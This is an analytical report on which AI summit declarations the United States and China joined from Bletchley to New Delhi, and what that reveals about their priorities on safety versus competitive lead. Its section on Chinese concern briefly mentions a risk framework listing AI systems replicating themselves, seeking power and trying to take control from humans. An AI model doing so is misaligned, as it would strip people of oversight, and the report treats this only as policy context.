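# What US and Chinese signatures on AI summit declarations show about their preferences

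## The summits, their declarations and who joined them

Since November 2023, governments have met at a series of international summits on artificial intelligence (AI), first at Bletchley Park in England, then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Each summit produced at least one declaration, a text of a few pages in which governments state their views on AI and what they intend to do about it. The declarations create no legal obligations, and each government can choose whether to sign.

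The United States and China have not always joined the same summit declarations. Both joined the Bletchley text. In Seoul, in May 2024, the US joined two further texts and China joined neither. In Paris, in February 2025, China joined and the US did not. Both joined again in New Delhi a year later. Commentators have read a lot into this sequence, mostly about how much each government cares about AI safety when it competes with staying ahead of the other.

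### How the series began and who hosts it

The UK government called the first summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives its purpose as identifying next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. About 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society attended. The countries present agreed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day. On the second, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed a plan, separate from the declaration, for testing new models before release.

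No treaty established the summit series, and hosting has passed from one willing government to the next. On the opening day at Bletchley, the UK government announced in *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) that South Korea would co-host a "mini virtual summit" within six months and France would host the next in-person summit a year later. The Korean event became a two-day summit that produced two declarations. The French summit slipped to February 2025. India co-chaired it and then hosted the fourth.

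Switzerland was chosen to host the fifth summit in much the same way. The Swiss government confirmed in January 2026 that it wanted to host and left the final decision to the Delhi summit, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' press release *AI Summit 2027* (2026). Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) reports that the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced at the Delhi summit that Geneva would host in 2027, and that the United Arab Emirates would follow in 2028. The Geneva summit is due on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

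Each summit's host picks its theme, and the themes have changed considerably. Britain held an "AI Safety Summit" in 2023, France an "AI Action Summit" and India an "AI Impact Summit" in 2026. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *France's AI Action Summit*, described the French change of name as a turn from safety towards adoption. CSIS also judged that consensus was much harder to reach in France because the summit had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, compared with Britain's small guest list. Brookings, in *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), put attendance at India's summit at 300,000 and called it more of a tradeshow than a policy conference. A government deciding whether to join in 2026 was therefore responding to a different host and a different subject than in 2023.

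### How governments draft and adopt a declaration

Most of the work on a summit declaration happens before the summit begins. The agreement on Bletchley's opening day suggests this. For Paris, there are written records of the earlier work, because the European Union needed its member states' approval before it could join the declaration.

On 5 February 2025, five days before the summit opened, the Council of the European Union, where ministers of the member states decide, began a written vote on letting the European Commission endorse the text for the Union. The Council's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that the vote closed on the evening of 6 February, after two extensions, with every delegation in favour. Italy voted yes but attached a reservation that it would decide later whether to take part in one of the projects in the text, a platform for "public interest AI", because it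 did not yet have enough details.

The draft in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), dated 7 February, still opens with "Participants from XX countries" but is otherwise very close to the version the summit released four days later. One sentence changed from saying that participants had "worked towards a mapping" of existing areas of AI governance to saying only that they take note of discussions in other international forums. So the wording could still change in the last days, but only slightly. Governments outside the EU presumably saw drafts on a similar timetable. If so, any that did not join the Paris statement had time to read what they were turning down.

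The Council's notice lists the Paris statement as an "NBI", a non-binding instrument, a label that would fit all five texts from the four summits. A treaty creates duties under international law, usually after each state has ratified it, and often sets up a way to check compliance. None of the summit texts has a ratification clause, a date of entry into force or a monitoring body, so a government that joins and then does nothing risks some embarrassment but no penalty. The New Delhi text repeatedly uses the words "voluntary" and "non-binding", and Daily Sabah, in *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), reported that it contained no concrete commitments.

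The texts also leave out military uses of AI. A footnote to the Paris statement limits it to civil uses, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". Governments have dealt with military AI in separate declarations.

### What counts as joining

News reports usually speak loosely of countries "signing" these texts. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) has no signatures on the UK government's page. It ends with "The countries represented were" and a list of names. The British press release of the same day describes countries as "agreeing" to the declaration in one paragraph and "endorsing" it in another, and quotes a minister who called it an agreement "signed by attendees".

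Later hosts listed adherents in other ways. Both Seoul texts name them in the opening line, as the leaders or ministers speaking. The Paris statement has a list of signatories, and the New Delhi declaration has a list of "endorsing countries/international organizations". A government does not have to attend a summit to join its declaration. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the summit, when it had already joined one of the Seoul texts.

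This report counts a government as having joined a declaration if it is listed as adopting, endorsing or signing it, whichever verb the host used, and as having declined if it had the chance to join but did not. That chance matters a good deal for China at Seoul, because a government cannot decline a text it was never offered.

Treating these acts of joining as equivalent hides a difference in how deliberate they were. At Bletchley, the same governments were on the guest list and the list of adherents, so a government that attended joined by default and would have had to object to stay off the list. In Paris and New Delhi, many governments attended without joining, so each name there reflects a choice about the text, separate from the choice to attend.

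### The record

The adherents in the table come from the official lists, except that the New Delhi figure includes countries that joined in the days after the summit.

| Date | Text | Host | United States | China | Adherents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | United Kingdom | Joined | Joined | 28 countries and the EU (New Zealand joined in October 2024) |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | Joined | Outside the leaders' session | 10 countries and the EU |
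| 22 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | Joined | Present, not on the list | 27 countries and the EU |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris statement | France, with India | Did not join | Joined | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
| 18–19 February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | India | Joined | Joined | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agency |

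The US joined four of the five texts and China three. They appear together only on the first and the last.

Joe Biden was US president during the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and Donald Trump during those in Paris and New Delhi. Differences in which declarations the US signed could as easily reflect the change of administration as a change of mind within one government. China had no such change of leadership over the same period.

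China is missing from both texts adopted at Seoul, which came from two different meetings. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces both. National leaders adopted the Seoul Declaration on the first day, in a session of eleven participants that did not include China. Ministers from a wider group adopted the longer Ministerial Statement on the second day. Brazil and Ireland, which like China had joined the Bletchley declaration, were also missing from the ministers' list, while Mexico and New Zealand were new. Evidently, a country could drop off the list between summits without attracting much attention.

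The missing US signature at Paris is easier to interpret. Vice President JD Vance spoke at the summit, and the German broadcaster DW (2025) reported that the US and the UK had declined to sign. But the UK's decision is a reason to be careful about inferring a country's preferences from a missing signature. The UK started the summit series, with safety as its theme, and CSIS reported that it declined for very different reasons from the US.

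### Why published counts differ

Published figures for how many countries joined are 58, 60, 61 and 64 for Paris, and 86, 88, 89 and 91 for New Delhi. They differ almost entirely because only some include organisations and because the lists kept changing after they were first published.

The first Paris list, in the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), came from the French president's press office and has 73 numbered entries. The first 58 entries are countries, but Estonia appears twice, so the list names 57 countries. The other 15 are organisations, including the UN, the OECD, a Paris university, a European consumer group and the AI company Hugging Face. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists Estonia once, adds Cambodia, and drops every organisation except the EU and the African Union Commission.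 It therefore has 60 adherents, of which 58 are countries, the same number the first list gives if Estonia is counted twice.

CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs, one more than the Canadian copy lists. A single later addition would explain the difference. The figure of 64 comes from *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, an article in the human-resources magazine HRD that gives no breakdown and also uses the figure 60. Counting Estonia twice and adding the six large intergovernmental bodies on the Élysée list gives 64, but it is a guess that HRD counted this way.

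The New Delhi numbers are simpler, because the Indian government announced them in stages. On 21 February 2026 the Indian state broadcaster News On AIR, in *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), reported a total of 88 countries and international organisations. India's IT minister said this comprised 86 countries and two organisations, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Three days later the ministry added Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala, bringing the total to 91, of which 89 are countries, according to the news agency IANS in *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89 countries and organisations, including Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala. The two organisations on its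 list are the EU and IFAD, the UN's fund for agricultural development.

None of this affects the American or Chinese entries, which are the same in every version, but it does affect how to read the growth of the series. The number of countries roughly doubled from 28 at Bletchley to 58 in Paris, but much of the increase came from EU members. Only six were listed individually at Bletchley, while all 27 were listed in Paris. The number of countries outside the EU rose from 22 at Bletchley to 31 in Paris and 62 in New Delhi, so most of the growth outside the EU came at the last summit. The New Delhi list includes the United States alongside Russia, Iran and Cuba, three countries that had joined none of the earlier texts. Such broad agreement is easier to reach on a text that requires very little of its adherents.

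### What a signature could show

Suppose two fishing companies share a bay. The owner of the bigger fleet might most want both companies to cap their catch, because otherwise the fish will run out, or might most want to keep fishing without a cap and stay bigger. Outsiders can judge which the owner prefers only by what the owner does. If the owner signs a contract that caps both fleets, they learn something, since an owner who cared most about staying bigger would probably have refused. They learn almost nothing if the owner signs a poster about the importance of healthy seas, because either kind of owner would sign it.

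For AI, mutual restraint, in which both governments accept limits on advanced AI, corresponds to the two caps. A unilateral lead, in which one government's AI sector stays ahead of the other's without such limits, corresponds to the bigger fleet. A government's ranking is the order in which it prefers the possible outcomes. A preference signal is an act from which observers infer that ranking, and joining or declining a summit declaration may be one. The poster is cheap talk, a statement that a government can make without giving anything up, so governments with quite different rankings can all make it.

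A government's support for limits can change even when its preferences do not, because governments view their own lead differently from a rival's. Suppose a government would most like to be ahead, would settle for mutual restraint, and most wants to avoid the other side being ahead. It has reason to resist limits while it is comfortably in front, and to call for them if it falls behind or expects to. Before concluding from a government's record that its preferences changed, then, one has to check whether its position in the race or the proposed text had changed.

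Even when a government clearly chooses to join a declaration, this shows only that it preferred joining to staying out. It may have liked the content, but it may also have wanted to please the host, avoid being conspicuously absent, or contrast itself with a rival that had just refused to join. A government that declines shows the opposite preference, and its reasons can be just as mixed.

The sequence from Bletchley to New Delhi is limited evidence of whether either government changed its ranking, and in which direction. There are only five texts from four summits, and the host, theme and wording changed from each summit to the next. Taken at face value, the table shows the US turning away from cooperation on AI in Paris and coming back a year later, and China dropping out at Seoul, then rejoining and staying in.

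Commentators have offered three main interpretations. One is that the US shifted its priority from safety to advantage, and that its refusal to sign in Paris made the shift public. Another is that China's signatures show real support for shared international rules on AI. The third is that neither country's signatures reveal much, because both governments put advantage first and gave up nothing by joining.

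## The view that Washington moved from safety to advantage

In November 2023 the US vice president travelled to the first AI summit and warned of threats to humanity's existence. Fifteen months later her successor told the third summit, in Paris, that he had not come to talk about AI safety. The case that the US changed its priorities rests more on this contrast and the accompanying policies than on the fact that the US did not sign the Paris declaration.

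### What US officials said

Two days before the Bletchley summit opened, President Joe Biden signed an executive order requiring companies that trained the most powerful AI models to share their safety test results with the government. In a speech in London on 1 November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris said that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons "could endanger the very existence of humanity", and called for global action against them. She also wanted governments to treat present harms as safety problems, and gave the example of an older man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm. She said that without regulation, some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers' wellbeing.

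On the same trip, Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute, a new office in the Commerce Department for testing advanced models. At the time of the Seoul summit, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced a plan to link the institute with similar ones abroad.

Vice President JD Vance began his Paris speech in February 2025 by saying that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said that "hand-wringing about safety", a phrase quoted by Brookings, would not win the AI future. According to CSIS, he presented the US as determined to keep its lead and willing to work with partners on its own terms, but not with authoritarian regimes that use AI for censorship and surveillance. Much of the speech was about Europe, and Vance attacked what he called "excessive regulation" by the EU, according to Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit*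 (2025). He added that some safety concerns remained, but said that governments had to focus on the opportunity.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the US delegation to New Delhi a year later. His speech, published as *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), is the clearest statement of the new position. He credited Vance with trying to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". He argued that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" holds back competition, protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He welcomed the summits' name changes but doubted that they were much more than cosmetic, since UN meetings on AI still had "a general atmosphere of fear". Harris had wanted global action, but Kratsios said "We totally reject global governance of AI"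 and argued that AI governance had to be local.

The speeches leave little doubt that the official message changed. But a speech, like a signature, commits a government to little, and a new administration has good reason to sound different from the one it defeated. Changes in domestic policy are better evidence, because they affect what American companies have to do.

### What changed in US policy

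Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending its requirement that companies share safety tests. Three days later he signed a replacement order, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The US had therefore removed a limit on its own companies three weeks before it declined to join the Paris summit statement.

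In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the time that regulation had been used "under the guise of national security". The center's new tasks included guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. In July the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, which Kratsios described in New Delhi as a strategy for winning the AI race.

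However, much of the earlier work, including much of the testing, continued under other names even though the administration dropped the word "safety" and the rules for companies. The renamed center still tests models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it still convenes the international network of safety institutes, as Brookings noted. Brookings also pointed to White House guidance from April 2025 that tells federal agencies to prioritise AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient". The Action Plan recommended government evaluations of frontier AI for national security risks and research on how to understand and control AI systems.

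In June 2026 Washington went well beyond testing when the Commerce Department forced the AI company Anthropic to disable access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the US, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Anthropic said the department had warned that the models could fall into the wrong hands. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, did not answer questions about Anthropic, but described a "very careful, deliberate approach" to releasing the most advanced models, meant to protect friendly countries from attacks.

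Biden's order had never stopped a company from offering a model to anyone. The Anthropic restriction is hard to reconcile with the claim that the Trump administration is indifferent to danger. It is consistent with a preference for a unilateral lead, since keeping foreigners away from the best American models both reduces misuse and preserves the lead. A State Department representative similarly told The National that American dominance and the protection of critical technologies were "not mutually exclusive". No other government had to agree to the restriction, and the US accepted no limit on building more powerful models.

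### The texts the US promoted

A government chooses the subject of a text it promotes itself, so promoting one shows more about its preferences than accepting or refusing a host's declaration that somebody else wrote. Between December 2025 and November 2026, the US promoted three international texts on AI, all through a group called Pax Silica.

The group began on 12 December 2025, when Helberg signed a declaration with representatives of Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the UK, according to the event page for Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). The *Pax Silica Declaration* is about supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and "frontier foundation models". Its signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies", act against dumping and overcapacity, and protect sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". These are all standard American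 complaints about China, though the declaration does not name it. Its only reference to safety is a remark that trustworthy systems are essential to security and prosperity. The EU signed on 25 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). After that month's Pax Silica summit, the group had 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*.

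At the same summit, 35 governments signed a second text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. It is less than two pages long and deals directly with how governments should regulate AI. The signatories aim for a "pro-growth regulatory environment" in which companies can "test, deploy, and scale" AI systems. Helberg told The National's reporter and others at the event that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". Kratsios had rejected global governance of AI four months earlier, but here the US was collecting signatures for a shared international position on AI regulation. The US seems to object less to international agreements as such than to agreements that lead towards restriction.

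The third text is the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, dated 15 November 2026. *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), reports that the State Department's statement lists ten signatories: the US, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the UK. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, gives the same ten. Early reports counted nine governments. InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, left out Singapore. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow.

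The San Francisco signatories treat economic security as the basis of national security. They promise to protect AI technologies whose illegal transfer could give another state a military or intelligence advantage, InternetUA reported. Guancha reported that "sensitive technologies" covers software, materials and know-how, as well as the parts and raw materials needed to make them, and that "critical infrastructure" ranges from ports to power systems. The State Department proposed five working groups to carry out these commitments. The text has no common list of controlled technologies and no binding export rule, so for now it adds little to the chip export controls the US already has.

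Four days later Trump met the Chinese and Russian presidents in Shenzhen, and the three issued a short joint text, reproduced in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). They agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, and the text also covers UN reform, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court. It does not mention AI, although Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump was evidently willing to join Xi in a statement on nuclear dangers, whereas that week's multilateral AI text was about protecting supply chains from China.

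Like the summit declarations, all three Pax Silica texts are non-binding. Signatories "aim", "seek" and "endeavour", and Bean reports that critics have called the initiative non-binding and unfocused. The texts don't show what the US would give up to achieve its aims, but they do show what it asks for when it drafts the text. Over a year, it did not ask other governments for any limits on frontier AI, which supports the view more strongly than its refusal in Paris does.

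### The reply from New Delhi

One objection to this view is that the US joined the New Delhi declaration only a year after declining to sign in Paris, while Trump was still president and the Action Plan was still in force. If declining in Paris showed that the US had put advantage ahead of safety, joining in New Delhi should show at least a partial return to prioritizing safety.

Brookings drew a cautious version of this conclusion. It considered the administration's endorsement notable because the administration had criticised multilateral organisations and withdrawn from several. The endorsement might reveal "some openness to voluntary and non-binding cooperation", even though the US still opposed binding rules and new international bodies. Brookings also noted that Kratsios had called policy frameworks that protect the public "necessary", but he was talking about American law and about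 winning public trust so that people would use AI more.

The rest of what the US did that week shows little sign of a return to safety. Kratsios told the summit that countries could put their own people first without joining international efforts that were "purely symbolic". The US then joined a declaration of voluntary measures. The Wire reported that on 20 February, on the sidelines of the summit, India signed the Pax Silica declaration and a separate addendum with the US in which both governments pledged innovation-friendly regulation. The two countries had announced the framework of a trade deal earlier that month. Given these dealings, the administration had good reason not to embarrass its host by refusing to sign a text that required nothing of it. No US official seems to have given this as the reason, but it explains the signature at least as well as a change of view on safety does.

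The US refusal to sign in Paris is also weak evidence for this view. The reported US objections were to the text's language on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment, although Semafor's headline called it an "AI safety declaration". According to CSIS, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, urged governments not to sign because the text was so vague. A government that cared a great deal about safety could therefore also have declined.

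So we can learn little from the Trump administration's two summit decisions about whether it cares more or less about safety than in 2025. Neither decision involved accepting a limit on American AI. The New Delhi decision should probably have surprised anyone who saw the Paris refusal as a turn away from safety, though people who had read the Action Plan and the repeal of Biden's order had no reason to be surprised.

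### One government or two administrations

The presidency passed from Biden to Trump between the Seoul and Paris summits, so "Washington moved" describes two administrations as if they were one actor that changed its mind. There is no Biden decision on the 2025 Paris declaration to compare with Trump's, so the summit record alone cannot show whether the country changed course.

The Republican Party's platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. At that time the US was still joining safety texts, as it had in Seoul two months earlier. Trump repealed the order on his first day in office, before he could have learned anything new about AI from inside the government. Both positions evidently existed in Washington at the same time, and the election decided which became policy.

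The timing of the US shift fits a change of president much better than a response to DeepSeek, though a change in the race could in principle have pushed any president in the same direction. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones, and the US lead suddenly looked smaller. A shrinking lead should, if anything, have made mutual restraint more attractive, but the US became less interested in limits. It might have reasoned that it could still pull away. Kratsios sounded confident in 2026, when he said that the four largest American AI companies would spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure that year.

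The two administrations may have differed less than their speeches suggest. Harris said in London that she and Biden rejected the "false choice" between protecting the public and advancing innovation. Biden's national security memorandum on AI, issued in October 2024, made it an objective for the US to lead the world's development of safe AI, and his administration tightened controls on chip exports to China throughout his term. His administration wanted both safety and the lead, and nobody at Bletchley or Seoul asked it to trade some of one for the other, so it is unclear whether Biden would have preferred mutual restraint to a unilateral lead.

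The evidence shows that US policy changed in one respect. Biden was willing to put safety requirements on American companies and talk about them abroad, and Trump removed those requirements. But there is no sign that the US ever agreed to accept limits together with China, so there is no clear earlier commitment for it to have abandoned.

Whether US preferences depend on the administration matters to any government that has to plan around the US beyond January 2029, when the next president takes office. Suppose an official in Tokyo or London is trying to predict whether the US would then join a text with real limits on frontier AI. She puts the probability at 60% under an administration like Biden's and 5% under one like Trump's. If the two administrations rank safety and advantage differently, and both kinds are equally likely to win the election, her forecast is about one in three. If the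 whole country has moved towards advantage, it is about 5% whoever wins. It is also about 5% if both parties put the US lead first from the beginning, in which case she misread Biden when she estimated 60%.

The numbers are invented, but what she should do depends heavily on which account is right. If the change is due entirely to the president, she should maintain a draft agreement and a network of safety institutes until 2029, since a new administration could take them up quickly. She should also discount whatever the US signs in the meantime, including Pax Silica, because a successor can drop it as easily as Trump dropped Biden's order. If the country as a whole has moved, she gains nothing by waiting and should seek agreements that work without the US. If both parties always put the US lead first, she can expect the US to keep joining texts that require little, whichever party is in power.

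She cannot be confident in any of these accounts, because the presidency has changed hands only once since the summits began. The 2024 platform and the first-day repeal support the account in which the two administrations differ, at least on domestic rules. She has less evidence about limits shared with China. Harris once spoke of existential threats, but it would be rash to assume from this that a Democratic president would accept such limits. An act of Congress would be a better guide than either party's speeches, since a new president cannot revoke one on the first day.

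## The view that Beijing's signatures show support for shared rules

On 6 November 2026 the standing committee of China's legislature ratified the agreement creating the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), Xinhua reported. China proposed the organization and will host it in Shanghai. Unlike the summit declarations, the agreement is a treaty. The agreement and China's signatures at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi are the main evidence that Beijing supports shared international rules for AI.

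One explanation for this record is that China's leaders are increasingly worried about the dangers of advanced AI and want governments to agree on common rules. Another is that they mostly want influence: a voice in writing the rules, goodwill in developing countries and fewer barriers to foreign technology. In that case China signs texts that serve those aims, whether or not they make AI safer. A government can have both motives, but the two lead to different decisions when a text deals with severe risks and offers China nothing else.

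### Chinese statements at Bletchley and Paris

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short list of principles, on 18 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. Several principles are about safety, such as keeping AI under human control and testing systems according to their risk. Others are about access. Beijing opposed "exclusive groups" and technological monopolies that keep other countries from developing AI, and asked for a bigger say for developing countries. The US had tightened its controls on AI chip exports to China the day before, so it was fairly clear that Beijing was objecting to US restrictions.

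Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister of science and technology, promoted the Initiative at Bletchley, according to Pandaily's *Chinese Representatives Attend the AI Safety Summit*. He told the opening session that China would "enhance dialogue and communication in AI safety with all sides" (NBC DFW, 2023). RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) reported that he also said China would work with Western governments to manage the risks and help create a global governance framework. But his delegation wanted developing countries to have more representation in AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023). Wu told the summit that countries of any size have an equal right to develop and use AI.

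China could pursue both aims at once at Bletchley. The declaration was about safety, and the invitation gave China a seat among the founding governments, despite objections from some British politicians.

Beijing sent a more senior official to Paris. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing attended as Xi's special envoy, although the delegation kept a low profile, according to Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*. Zhang said that China was willing to work with other countries to safeguard security and to share its achievements in AI. CGTN's *Why won't U.S., UK sign AI pact despite criticism* (2025) quoted a longer comment that Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun made the day after the summit. He mentioned AI safety once, in a list that also included innovation. The rest of his comment was about helping developing nations, promoting open-source AI and opposing "the politicization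 of trade and technology under the pretext of national security".

The Paris statement was mostly about access and inclusion and said little about extreme risks, so it suited most of what Guo listed. Signing it also let China appear more cooperative than the US, which had just refused. Neither Zhang's remarks nor Guo's suggest that worry about advanced AI was China's main reason for signing.

### Signs of growing concern

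The evidence that Beijing is concerned about AI risks has become stronger since then. In September 2024, a few months before the Paris summit, China's cybersecurity standards committee published a risk framework that listed the possibility that AI systems might one day replicate themselves, seek power and try to take control from humans. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, one of the country's seven most senior officials, warned the World Economic Forum in Davos about unrestrained competition in AI. Concordia AI (2025), a Beijing AI safety organisation, reported his warning in its newsletter and also reported that 17 Chinese companies had endorsed a set of safety commitments.

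The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that China was talking "more concretely about catastrophic risks from frontier AI" and about the need for countries to coordinate, even as DeepSeek's success led the government to rely more heavily on AI for economic growth.

Xi went further in July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in person for the first time. DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, collected comments on the speech in its *Forum*. There, Rebecca Arcesati of the German think tank MERICS noted that Xi referred to "loss of control". He had used the phrase in January about future technologies in general, but was not previously known to have applied it to AI. Xi also called for new AI laws, systems to monitor technical risks, and emergency response mechanisms. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected more testing of models before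 release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies can publish.

Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, another consultancy, offered a reason why the concern might be sincere. While Chinese models lagged, decision makers in Beijing treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought regulating applications was enough. Now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, dangers that once seemed to be someone else's problem could start in a Chinese laboratory. But Lu also saw a commercial incentive, because China wants other countries to adopt its models and showing that it shares their worries should help. Lu left open whether the change was strategic or opportunistic.

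Other specialists disagree about how far the concern extends. In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Paul Triolo called Xi's comments on safety "groundbreaking" and reported that a leading safety researcher had joked that they "could have been written by me". Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the same conference, was more sceptical. His contacts close to the regulators understood "safety" mainly as information security and control over content. He found that Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as complying with rules, and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. He thought proposals to cooperate on loss of control would make no progress, but proposals to stop criminals and terrorists from using AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons might do better.

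The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they are partly about different people. Triolo wrote mostly about institutes that evaluate AI systems, and Graylin about regulators and companies. Graylin also noticed that some safety institutions were paying more attention to loss of control. China seems to have a serious and growing community of safety researchers and a leader who now uses some of their language, but regulators who still spend most of their effort on other things. Arcesati thought it unclear whether Xi and China's other leaders worry about AI systems pursuing the wrong goals, as safety researchers abroad do, or about something broader, such as people losing their own judgement and power as they rely more on AI.

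If Lu is right that Beijing considered model safety a low priority while its models lagged, then concern about safety was probably not its main reason for joining the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. Growing concern may be a good guide to what China will sign next, but it explains the earlier signatures less well.

### What China promotes when it writes the text

China's wish for influence has been much more constant, and it is easiest to see in the texts that China writes itself. The government released its Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025. In translation, Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opens by pairing "unprecedented opportunities" with unprecedented risks, but the rest is less balanced. One of the plan's thirteen points is devoted to safety governance, including risk assessment and sharing information about threats.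 Most of the others concern innovation, infrastructure, data, open-source communities and help for developing countries.

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at the same conference. No country formally announced that it would join until the signing ceremony on 16 July 2026, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body meant to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists the 37 members WAICO had by August. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Iran, but not the US or any government that has hosted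 an AI summit.

A Council of members will make WAICO's decisions and a Secretariat will carry them out. SESEC gives three priorities:

- training, joint research and other help for countries with little AI capacity
- matching countries that need AI technology with suppliers, and building open-source projects together
- supporting the UN's work on digital development and AI governance

The founding agreement also mentions reducing risks, but none of the three priorities involves limits on frontier AI or tests for dangerous capabilities. Xi offered 5,000 training places over five years to people from developing countries, and cooperation centres with the African Union and with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he described WAICO as an answer to the call of the "Global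 South", the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

WAICO operates outside the UN system, and Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) described it as a sign of Beijing's ambition to lead on global AI standards. Schaefer went further and called it a way to bring the Global South onto Chinese chips, models and software. She thought China's popular open models gave it a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology while the US has no cheap open alternative. But she wanted a broader range of countries to sign before she would believe WAICO was gaining ground.

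Graylin's account of what his Chinese contacts wanted from Washington also fits the influence explanation. They asked most often for the US to take Chinese companies off its sanctions and export-control lists. They also wanted access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips. These conversations were private, so they are weaker evidence than an official position. Several of the same people also volunteered their support for an international standard for safety evaluations, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. This suggests they cared about more than access to chips.

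It would also be unfair to treat China's focus on developing countries as proof that it doesn't care about safety, because many governments want the same thing. The UN received more than 1,500 submissions for its first global dialogue on AI governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. Graylin reported that most non-government groups ranked safety first, but governments gave priority to building capacity. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing of the WAICO agreement and called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative.

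Graylin concluded that Beijing intends WAICO to rival the UN, but that in practice WAICO will complement it. If so, a country could get useful training from WAICO whatever China's motives are. But intent matters more for judging what China prefers. From 2023 to 2026, Beijing consistently asked for a larger voice for developing countries and fewer technological barriers. It has also mentioned safety throughout, but has built much less to promote it.

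China will evidently also agree to texts that do not focus on safety. In September 2026, its representatives were among the G20 innovation ministers who agreed to a statement on emerging technologies, according to a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). The US held the G20 presidency, and the ministers endorsed "pro-innovation policy" and workforce development.

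### The safety network China presented in Paris

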